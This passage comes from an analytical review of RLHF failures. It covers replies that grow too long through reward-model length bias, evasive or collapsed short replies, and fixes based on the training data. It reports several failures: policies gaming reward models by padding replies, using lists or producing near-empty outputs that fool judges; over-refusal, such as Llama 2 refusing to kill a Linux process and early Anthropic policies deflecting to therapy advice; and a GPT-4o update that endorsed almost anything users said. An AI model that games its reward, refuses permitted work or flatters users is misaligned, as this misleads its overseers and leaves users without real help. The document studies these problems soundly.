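- They tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values prevented the policy from learning.
- They subtracted a running average from the reward and divided it by a running estimate of its standard deviation. This is reward scaling, which other teams had used to steady training. It also changes the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty, so it may work partly like a change in β.
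- They added a length term, (1 − n/N) × σ, where N is roughly the SFT model's average length and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. A reply of twice the usual length loses one standard deviation.
- They left out replies more than 24 tokens longer than N and put other replies from the same batch in their place, so that no update could encourage the long ones.

The table gives average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

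| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Higher β | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72 (44%) |
| Long replies left out | 127 (48%) | Failed | Failed |

Four of the 12 runs failed, and all four used the length penalty or left out long replies. The other eight all produced longer replies than the SFT model and earned less reward than standard PPO. On WebGPT, reward scaling cut the average reply by 44%, from 230 tokens to 128, and its 49% win rate against standard PPO was not significantly different from an even split. The annotators therefore gained little from the extra length of standard PPO's replies.

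A simplified calculation suggests why the KL penalty restrains length so weakly. If a model has a constant 1% chance of ending its reply at each token, halving that chance adds 100 tokens to the average reply and gives a KL divergence of about 0.31. With β at 0.04, the penalty for those 100 tokens is 0.012 points. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points while replies grew by 130 tokens. If nearly all of that gain came from length, the reward rose by about 0.63 points per 100 tokens.

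The penalty is larger than this for real models, because the end-of-sequence token is very probable once an answer is complete. Lowering its probability at one such point from 90% to 10% gives a divergence of about 1.76 and a penalty of 0.07 points, or 0.21 with β at 0.12. The larger penalty discourages continuing more strongly, which fits the short WebGPT replies under the higher β. But on RLCD the higher β did not shorten replies at all.

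Singhal and colleagues conclude that the problem originates in the reward model rather than in PPO. Length rose under every change they tried that trained successfully, and a similar share of the reward gain still came from length. When they blocked long replies, the reward often stopped rising. They also measured how closely the reward models' scores tracked length. Among eight replies to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. At a correlation of 0.72, length accounts for about half of the variation in the score.

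The failed runs are weaker evidence than they seem. A run can fail because its settings suit standard PPO but not the modified version, or because replacing long replies with others from the batch leaves less varied text to learn from. The successful runs don't rule out the algorithm as a cause either, because length would still rise under all of these changes if PPO lengthened replies regardless of the reward.

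To separate the two causes, the team ran one small additional experiment that kept PPO but changed the reward. They trained a reward model to favor harmless replies, using human preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Its reward had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because refusals are often both short and harmless. PPO with this reward did not lengthen replies, although the outputs eventually began to look strange. This is only a single run, but it is the best evidence in the paper that the growth depends on the reward. It is consistent with the audio experiments of Yu and colleagues, in which GRPO shortened or lengthened replies depending on the reward.

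Singhal and colleagues traced the reward model's length bias to the preference pairs and to how reward models learn from them. DPO has no separate reward model, but when they ran it on the same data, average length still rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Wang, Tian and colleagues also think the problem extends beyond the reward model, because DPO develops similar shortcuts with enough training.

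### Whether newer reward models still favor length

All of this concerns reward models built on a language model from 2023, but the bias was still widespread a year later. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that in 2024 Huang, Qiu and colleagues corrected the scores of 33 reward models for length. This raised the models' average by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better reply. Developers have since tried to remove the bias in training.

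*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined how this had changed. It compared a 2023 OpenAssistant reward model, built on a smaller kind of language model called DeBERTa, with four newer ones, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the Skywork models, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench 2 ranking when the team wrote the paper.

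They used grade-school math questions, where an answer's correctness does not depend on its length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 100 solutions to each question, and the team picked one correct and one incorrect answer from these. The two were similar in length, averaging 171 words for the correct answers and 184 for the incorrect ones. The same model then rewrote each correct answer to be much more verbose without changing the result, which raised the average to 477 words.

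Each reward model scored the incorrect answer against the concise correct answer, and then against the verbose correct answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct answer scored higher. A reward model that ignored length would get the same accuracy with both versions. The last two columns show the average correlation between length and reward, first for general chat prompts and then for mathematics. They come from a separate test in which each reward model scored 64 replies to each prompt.

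| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Length correlation, chat | Length correlation, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 | +0.022 |

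The old model had the highest accuracy on verbose answers, 83.7%, because it favored long answers and the verbose ones happened to be correct. When the answers were of similar length, it was no more accurate than chance, so the 83.7% doesn't reflect skill at mathematics. If the incorrect answers had been the long ones, the same bias would have made it wrong most of the time.

All four newer models showed the opposite pattern. They could usually identify the correct answer when it was concise, but their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when it was verbose. In many of these pairs, they scored a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long replies.

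Lower quality in the rewritten answers could also explain part of the drop. An eight-billion-parameter model that stretches a solution to almost three times its length may add clumsy explanations or mistakes, and a good reward model should score those lower. When the team removed a component associated with verbosity from the models' internal representations, accuracy on verbose answers recovered significantly in three of the four newer models. But they derived that component from the same kind of rewriting, so it may include other features of the rewritten text besides length.

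The team also measured the correlation between length and reward across the replies in RewardBench 2. Longer replies had higher rewards, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for the old one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the accuracy figures, because the correlations combine replies to many different prompts. Some prompts call for longer replies than others, and if those replies also tend to score higher, length and reward will correlate even if length has no effect on the rewards within any single prompt.

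For training, the correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt matters more, because a policy can change its reply but not the prompt. The last two columns of the table show this correlation. It ranges from −0.061 to +0.134 in the newer models, whereas Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 by a similar method. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different prompts and different models to write the replies, but the gap is large. Even at 0.134, the strongest correlation among the newer models, length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in reward.

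The old premise is therefore much weaker for these reward models, and in mathematics it may be reversed. They could still cause runaway length in chat, because three of the four give slightly higher scores to longer chat replies, the KL penalty for ending later can be very small, and training can amplify a weak preference over many steps. Fein and colleagues did not train policies against these models, so their results don't show how much training would amplify the preference.

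### Whether policies still grow longer

Training runs from 2025 and 2026 still produce longer replies, though the reward model is not always clearly the cause. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used RLHF to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. With standard GRPO, average length on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescales the rewards kept the average at 1,178 and raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8, comparable to or better than standard GRPO, so the extra 1,100 or so tokens were mostly unnecessary. The paper attributes the growth to length bias in the reward, but the comparison does not rule out that GRPO itself contributed.

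*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) more directly compares a reward model with a program that checks answers. On AlpacaEval, the set of chat instructions described earlier, the starting model averaged 668 tokens per reply. Training with the checking program reduced this to between 434 and 440. With a reward model, the average depended on the training prompts: 400 tokens after training on mathematics, 528 on prompts from the web, 665 on a mixture of mathematics and chat, and 729 on chat alone.

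Replies grew only with chat prompts, and by just 9% over the starting model. If this reward model had simply favored every extra token, they should have grown in all four runs. The growth was also not the main source of the improvement in quality. On Arena-Hard, correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the runs that included open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change the models' ranking. Singhal and colleagues, by contrast, had found that almost all of the reward gain on WebGPT came from length.

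In some systems the growth occurs in text that the reward model never receives. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an open NVIDIA model that reasons in writing before it answers, describes a rapid increase in length during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning. The reward model judged only the final answer, so a preference for long answers could not have directly rewarded that growth. The NVIDIA team compares the growth to how reasoning models learn to use more computation to earn higher rewards, but considers much of it redundant for ordinary chat prompts. They added a bonus for replies that were shorter than others to the same prompt, and verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

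## The case that the reward causes collapse into short replies

A reward can shorten replies in two ways. It may subtract points for faults such as false or harmful statements, and a shorter reply has fewer chances to contain one. Or it may give points only for one property that a few words can supply, such as the letter of the correct option, so further text adds nothing to the score. Neither kind of reward has to favor short text directly, so correcting a reward model for length bias might not prevent the collapse.

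### A worked example

Suppose a user asks what Jupiter is like, and the policy can make up to six claims. The reward adds 6 points for the first claim, 5 for the second, and so on down to 1 for the sixth, because the most useful facts come first. Each claim has a 10% chance of being false, and the reward subtracts a fixed penalty for every false claim. With a penalty of 25 points, the reward subtracts an average of 2.5 points per claim. The last three columns show the expected score under three different penalties.

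| Claims | Points before penalties | Penalty of 25 | Penalty of 45 | Penalty of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | **2** | −3 |
| 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | −6 |
| 4 | 18 | **8** | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | 20 | 7.5 | −2.5 | −15 |
| 6 | 21 | 6 | −6 | −21 |

Adding a claim raises the expected score as long as it gains more points than it loses on average. The reply with the highest expected score has four claims when the penalty is 25, two when it is 45 and none when it is 70. At 70, the policy scores highest with something like "I can't answer that", although the facts about Jupiter are as useful to the user as they were at the lower penalties.

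A higher chance of a fault has the same effect as a larger penalty. If the penalty stays at 25 but 30% of claims are false, the penalty averages 7.5 points per claim, more than even the first claim adds. The same reward can therefore favor a full answer about Jupiter and a refusal on a subject where the policy makes more mistakes.

Suppose the reward gives 10 points to a reply with no false claims and nothing to any other reply. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, a reply with one claim scores 9 points on average, two claims 8.1, four 6.6 and six 5.3. An empty reply scores 10. The best length is zero at any error rate, because the reward gives no credit for useful content.

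### Evasive replies from harmlessness training

Anthropic ran into the first problem with models that are now several generations old. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, so that the conversation would keep moving in that direction.

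The team then trained reward models, which it calls preference models, on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than random guessing on the other kind. For example, a model trained only on harmlessness data tended to score the less helpful of two replies higher.

Larger reward models lost less accuracy when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that the larger models could better distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so could apply a different standard to each.

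Even so, many of the project's early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The team attributes this to over-optimization for harmlessness. On hostile prompts, the policies' harmlessness scores had risen to the top end of the range found in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

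Refusing was easier to learn than being helpful. A policy could score well on a hostile prompt by recognizing the request as harmful and replying with something like "I can't answer that", whereas a helpful reply takes a different skill for every request. Later turns of the conversations also seldom included a more thoughtful response than a refusal, such as an attempt to talk the user out of a harmful request, because crowdworkers had always chosen the more harmful reply.

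The KL penalty could do little to stop this, because the Anthropic team set β at only 0.001. If the reference model gave a stock reply once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always gave it would lose about 0.007 points, which even a slight gain in reward would outweigh.

This is good evidence of evasive replies, but weaker evidence of short ones. Bai and colleagues report no reply lengths for these policies, and advice to see a therapist can be several sentences long. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, so the mix of prompts had some influence as well as the reward.

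### Anthropic's remedy

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced an assistant's evasive replies to its training labels, in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. An assistant trained on those labels could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after encountering an objectionable request.

Their remedy changed the starting model as well as the reward. A model trained only to be helpful answered a hostile prompt, criticized its answer against a written principle, and revised it. For example, when a user asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then revised its answer to decline because this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The team made four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and used them, together with ordinary helpful replies, for supervised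 fine-tuning. As a result, the policy could already decline with an explanation when reinforcement learning began.

A language model replaced the crowdworkers who had judged harm. It compared pairs of replies using one of 16 principles, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. A single reward model then learned from these comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

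The paper describes the resulting policy as "virtually never evasive" and supports this with sample replies. Crowdworkers also rated it as more harmless than policies trained on the older labels, but they had been instructed to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. Under those instructions, the harmlessness rating of the older kind of policy fell late in training. The team suspects that this policy was becoming increasingly evasive, since its reward model had learned from labels collected before the instructions changed.

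The comparison supports the view that the reward caused the evasiveness, but doesn't isolate the reward's effect. The new policy had a different starting model, different labels and a different set of principles, and any of these could have contributed to the difference.

Too much training against the new reward produced a different stock reply. Some policies became overly harsh, or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy's reply immediately rejected the idea and then reassured the user for several sentences, which is closer to padding than to a collapse into short replies.

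One of the adjustments resembles lowering the penalty in the worked example. When the judging model reasoned step by step before comparing two replies, it usually assigned one of them a probability close to 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the replies less extreme. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 99% corresponds to a score difference of 4.6 points, while 60% corresponds to only 0.4. The limit therefore reduced the score differences implied by the labels.

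### Over-refusal since 2023

The best-known later case is Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023. When asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), it refused on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) attributes such refusals to a mismatch between the reward and what users want. It argues that the reward model gives too much credit to phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, and the policy learns to produce them. Developers can miss this if they assume that a rising reward means a better model.

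Lambert and Calandra also mention the "cases of laziness" that OpenAI acknowledged in a version of ChatGPT. But their position paper has no experiments and doesn't show that the reward caused this behavior.

In a later lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert attributes the refusals of 2023 to an overly cautious period in development, when safety was one of the things developers could really steer with RLHF. He recalls that complaints about the refusals faded quickly, which fits the reward explanation if developers stopped rewarding so much caution. But he gives no refusal rates, and developers also changed their data and models over the same years.

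The lecture also covers a failure from April 2025 with a similar mechanism but a different result. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after release because the model endorsed almost anything users told it. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and during training this part outweighed the main rewards. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to improve. That objective was refusing for Anthropic's policies in 2022 and agreeing with the user for GPT-4o.

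### A reward for factual consistency

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) provide clearer evidence about length. They used PPO to train policies on three tasks with different rewards. In one task, a T5 model with 770 million parameters summarized news articles. Its reward came from a second model that judged whether the summary followed from the article, and the reward did not depend on how much of the article the summary covered.

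Summaries quickly became shorter during training and contained fewer numbers. The team plots both declines but does not state their size. A summary with fewer details has fewer ways to contradict its source. For instance, one article in the paper's examples covers a court case and gives the ages of four defendants and the years of the alleged offenses, which a summary can avoid getting wrong by leaving them out.

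This is much like the second reward in the worked example, which depended only on the absence of false claims. But the collapse was partial, since the policy still wrote summaries, though shorter and vaguer ones. It was also already limited to 64 tokens.

The other two tasks used rewards learned from people's preferences. When the same T5 model summarized Reddit posts under such a reward, its summaries roughly doubled in length. They also copied more from the posts, and the longest sequence of characters shared by post and summary doubled. The third task trained a different policy as a chat assistant on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in those data. After training with three of the five reward models tested, about 50% of the policy's replies were lists.

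| Task | What the reward measured | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Whether the summary follows from the article | Shorter, with fewer numbers |
| Reddit summaries | Learned human preference | About twice as long, with more copying |
| Chat assistant | Learned human preference | Lists rose from about 8% to about 50% of replies in three of five runs |

The two summary tasks are close to a controlled comparison. They used the same starting model, algorithm, learning rate and number of training steps, yet one reward shortened the summaries and the other lengthened them. The articles, length caps and strength of the KL penalty also differed, but an algorithm that always pushed length in one direction could not explain both results.

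Judge models can also lead policies to give replies with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter judge collapsed to replies of fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence surged.

### Why several reward models did not help

Combining several reward models might compensate for a flaw in any one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained 25 reward models of each size for each task. They pretrained five times from different random starting points and fine-tuned each result five times. They then combined five reward models into an ensemble, using the average, median, or lowest score, or the average minus the standard deviation.

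Ensembles did help when their members made different mistakes. One test sampled 64 summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one with the highest reward. When a single reward model picked the summary, a larger reward model acting as the judge scored it above an ordinary SFT summary 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

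For example, an ensemble can score a reply by averaging its reward models' scores and subtracting their standard deviation. If one of five models wrongly gives a reply 6 points and the others give it 0, the average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 2.4, so the ensemble's score is −1.2 and the policy isn't rewarded for that reply. If all five give a vague summary 2 points, the standard deviation is zero and the summary keeps its full 2 points.

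The second situation occurred with the news summaries. Each reward model in the ensemble led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and so did the full ensemble. The team's general explanation is that ensemble members disagree mainly about borderline cases. As training moves the policy's replies away from the reward models' training data, the members can all make the same error, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

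There is also a simpler explanation for the factuality reward. A vague summary may be consistent with its article, in which case all five models are right to score it highly. Their scores don't measure detail, so averaging them can't correct for vagueness. More accurate reward models would have had the same problem. On held-out examples, the factuality models were already right 87% to 91% of the time, compared with 66% to 71% for the reward models trained on preferences between Reddit summaries.

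### When a similar reward does not collapse the policy

The main objection is that similar rewards do not always shorten replies. Replies collapsed in length after Yu and colleagues rewarded right answers in their audio experiments, but solutions grew much longer after Shrivastava and colleagues did the same in a GRPO run. Singhal and colleagues reported no collapse in their safety-trained policy, although shorter replies tended to receive higher rewards.

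The best reply length depends on the task and the policy as well as the reward. In the worked example with a penalty of 25, silence is the best reply for any policy whose claims are false more than 24% of the time, while a more accurate policy does better by answering. In mathematics, a reward for right answers can favor longer replies, because longer working can lead to more right answers.

This doesn't fully account for the audio collapse, because the reward in that run did not favor brevity. The reward alone could explain the collapse only if reasoning made the answers worse or caused formatting mistakes, which Yu and colleagues did not test.

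Runs that seem to share a reward may also differ in what they reward. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for the chat assistant had nearly identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point at each size. Yet about half the replies became lists under only three of the five models compared. Retraining a reward model on the same data can therefore change what a policy learns to exploit. This argument doesn't apply when a program checks the answers, because the program gives the same answer the same score every time.

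The starting model also affects how soon a reward causes collapse, because PPO and GRPO learn only from replies the policy writes. Suppose a refusal would earn the highest reward. If the starting model refuses once in 1,000 replies, a GRPO group of eight contains a refusal less than 1% of the time, and many updates may pass before the policy learns to refuse. If it refuses once in ten replies, 57% of groups contain a refusal. The same reward could therefore collapse the second model early in training but leave the first unaffected for much longer.

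## The case that the training data cause the failures

A reward model learns its preferences from labelled pairs, so a reward that favours the wrong length may reproduce a fault in those pairs. If so, a new algorithm would change little, and better data could fix both padded replies and very short ones. Anthropic's evasive models of 2022 fit this account, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests and the reward model learned to do the same.

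Training data can cause these failures in three ways. The labels may favour long replies, because people (or models labelling in their place) chose those more often. The labels may be so inconsistent that a reward model can learn little from them except an easy cue such as length. Or a single training example may give full reward to a shortcut, such as an answer with no working.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe how a reward model comes to use length as a shortcut. Because length helps predict the labels in the training data, the model relies on it and then incorrectly scores replies whose length doesn't reflect their quality, such as padded ones.

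### How far the labels favour length

The labels that Singhal and colleagues used favour length only modestly, with the longer reply preferred in 55.7% (WebGPT) to 63.1% (RLCD) of pairs. If a reward model's scores depended only on which reply was longer, the Bradley-Terry formula would fit the labels best when the longer reply scored 0.23 points higher on WebGPT and 0.54 points higher on RLCD.

The size of the imbalance also does not predict the size of the bias. WebGPT has the smallest imbalance of the three datasets, but its reward model had the strongest correlation between length and score. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but if reward models only reproduced the imbalance in their training data, WebGPT's should have been the least biased.

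In some newer datasets, preferred and rejected replies are closer in length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines one where preferred replies average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset, analysed 5,000 prompts with five candidate replies each. The chosen replies were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate was chosen for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The paper concludes that length was not the main factor. But a reward model chose the replies, so any bias it has goes into the data for the next model. With such datasets, it is hard to say whether a bias started in the data or the reward model.

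An imbalance toward longer answers isn't always a fault in the labels. If labelers chose longer answers because those answers explained more, the labels are right, and evening them out discards good evidence. Hu and colleagues made the same point about judge models.

### Balancing the pairs by length

Singhal and colleagues tested the data explanation by changing the preference pairs and training new reward models. For length balancing, they grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two replies, in steps of ten tokens. For example, if the preferred reply was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they removed pairs at random from the larger group until both groups were the same size. Length alone could then no longer predict which reply was preferred.

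They also added 25% more pairs through random pairing, which takes the rejected reply to a prompt and labels it as better than a reply to an unrelated prompt. Length does little to predict the label in such a pair, so the reward model has to detect whether a reply addresses the prompt.

The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and, in brackets, the correlation between length and score among eight replies to the same prompt.

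| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Random pairs added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation and nearly all of the reward model's accuracy. Balancing requires discarding only about a ninth of these pairs, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop. The reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy stayed well above chance, so those pairs contain other features that a model can learn.

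The RLCD result fits the data explanation poorly, because balancing barely changed the correlation. One possible reason is that balancing evens out the length of the paired replies but not their content. The worse RLCD replies came from prompts that asked for unhelpful answers, so a reward model could still learn from balanced pairs that specific, detailed replies are better. It would then score long replies higher because they tend to have more detail. In that case, some of the remaining 0.62 correlation would come from a preference for content rather than length, but the experiment can't separate the two.

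The team then ran PPO against the new reward models. This table shows average reply length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO.

| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard PPO) | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Balanced by length | Not reported | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Random pairs added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

The balanced Stack run is the best evidence for the data explanation. Its replies were shorter than the SFT model's, which averaged 203 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's much longer ones. None of the changes to PPO described earlier did both on any dataset. The balanced run may have won partly because its replies were complete, since most of standard PPO's Stack replies hit the 256-token cap and were cut off. That can't be the whole reason, because the run with random pairs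 also reached the cap and won 58% of comparisons.

The other runs are less encouraging. On RLCD, random pairing lowered the correlation between length and score on the SFT model's replies from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's replies grew from 94 tokens to 112. Weakening this correlation therefore does not guarantee shorter replies from the policy.

### Labels that are too noisy to learn from

To find out why length influenced the reward models so strongly, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through five passes over the training data. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the preferred reply's score and averaged the difference over every pass except the first. A large positive average means the model learned the label with confidence, while a large negative average means it confidently favored the rejected reply.

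For most pairs, the average gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies stayed close to zero throughout training, so the model never clearly favored either reply. A gap of 0.1 points corresponds to a 52.5% chance that the higher-scoring reply is preferred, little better than a guess.

On the minority of pairs where the model was confident, it usually picked the longer reply, whether or not that matched the label. When the researchers grouped pairs by confidence, the share in which the longer reply was the preferred one rose steadily with confidence. The pattern was clearest on the WebGPT dataset, where almost none of PPO's reward gain remained when comparing replies of equal length.

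Noisy labels could produce this result even if labelers have only a slight preference for length. Suppose labelers disagree about whether a cautious answer is better than a bold one. Their conflicting labels push the reward model in opposite directions and roughly cancel, while the slight preference for length pushes it in the same direction across thousands of pairs and accumulates.

The correlation between length and score can be high even if length has a small effect, as long as everything else the model has learned also has a small effect. Suppose differences in length spread the scores of replies to one prompt by 0.2 points (one standard deviation). If everything else also spreads them by 0.2 points, independently of length, the correlation is 0.71. If everything else spreads them by 0.6 points, the correlation is 0.32, although the effect of length is the same. This would explain how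 WebGPT could have the weakest imbalance but the strongest correlation.

If a small set of easy pairs were teaching the reward model to rely on length, removing them should weaken the correlation between reward and length. "A Long Way to Go" tested this by training new reward models on about half of each dataset, selected for low confidence. The correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. It fell further on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy there dropped by more than ten points. Policies trained with these reward models still wrote longer replies than the SFT model on all three datasets. The paper concludes that length bias arises because reward models cannot learn clear features from most of their data.

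### Whether the fault is in the data or the learner

That conclusion could mean that the pairs contain no clear signal, so any reward model would fall back on length, or that the signal is there and this reward model failed to extract it. The Stack result favours the first explanation, because the same type of model learned other features once length was useless. However, the correlation persisted on balanced RLCD pairs, which suggests that the reward model is also partly responsible, unless the correlation there reflects content.

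Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a theoretical reason why data alone cannot determine what a reward model learns. Many reward functions fit the same set of preferences, and collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. If the preferred replies in a dataset are both longer and better explained, a reward for length and a reward for good explanation both fit the labels. Which one the model learns depends on which is easier for it to learn.

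Measurements on more recent reward models also point to the learner. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared human judges' choices with those of reward models trained on the Skywork preference collection. People were slightly less likely to choose replies with the exaggerated feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose them (+0.36).

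The people who labelled the training pairs, however, also tended to prefer replies with lists or jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one reply used a list, they preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies small artifacts in the data. The comparison between these labels and the judgments of rewritten replies is suggestive but not exact, because different people made those judgments and they saw a different kind of text.

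Tests of remedies don't cleanly separate the two causes. Adding pairs in which the exaggerated reply was labelled as worse reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, so new data helped, but most of the disagreement remained. Ye and colleagues kept the labels and changed the training objective to penalize correlations between the reward model's score and features such as length. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar preference data and less reliance on shortcuts in the resulting policies. If the same labels can produce a less biased reward model, the labels alone are not enough to cause the bias.

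The evidence on padding suggests that length is a cue in the training data and that the model relies on it more than the data warrant. Changing the data may still be the better fix in practice, because a developer can write comparison pairs in which the longer reply is the worse one.

### Pairs that separate content from wording

Balancing the data only removes pairs, and content and length still vary together in the pairs that remain. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead generated the missing comparison on a large scale by asking what reward the same content would have received in fewer words.

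They started from a collection of 699,000 preference pairs and kept those in which the preferred reply was clearly longer, though not extremely so. From the roughly 225,000 that qualified they drew 50,000. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then made two kinds of edit:

- It changed the length and kept the meaning, for example by cutting filler and repeated sentences, until the reply matched the length of the one it competed with.
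- It changed the content and kept the length, for example by removing a detail or replacing a fact.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a reward model ranked one reply above another because of its length. Suppose the model scores an 80-word reply to a question about Jupiter, much of it filler, above a 30-word reply. GPT-4o-mini then cuts the longer reply to 30 words, keeping the same facts. If the reward model now scores the other reply higher, length must have decided the original ranking. Kim and colleagues made several such edits per pair and called a pair length-biased if more than half of them reversed the ranking.

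By this test, 47.4% of 49,861 pairs were length-biased. This figure describes the choices of one reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, not people's choices. The sample contained only pairs in which the longer reply had won, so the rate over the whole dataset would probably be lower.

The team relabelled the biased pairs to favour the rival over the shortened reply, and added pairs in which an original reply beat a degraded copy of the same length. They then trained an existing reward model further on the combined set of about 412,000 pairs. They tested it on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter reply. The original model's rankings matched those votes only 24.9% of the time, and the retrained model's matched 49.3% of the time.

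The retrained model no longer consistently chose the longer reply, but it picked the better reply in about 50% of these pairs, no better than chance. Its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, which is still close to guessing.

The effect on policies was much larger. Kim and colleagues ran PPO from the same SFT model with each reward model, then compared the resulting policies with Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval. ODIN is an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

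| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| PPO, original reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| PPO, ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The retrained reward model cut the average reply length by 45% and raised the win rate by both measures. Shorter replies alone do not explain the gain, because the ODIN policy's replies were even shorter and it did much worse.

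This experiment is strong evidence that changing the data changes reply length, but weaker evidence that biased data had caused runaway growth, because no runaway growth occurred. After PPO with the biased reward model, replies were almost the same length as the SFT model's. The SFT model was already writing long replies, and the policy learned from the new data to shorten them.

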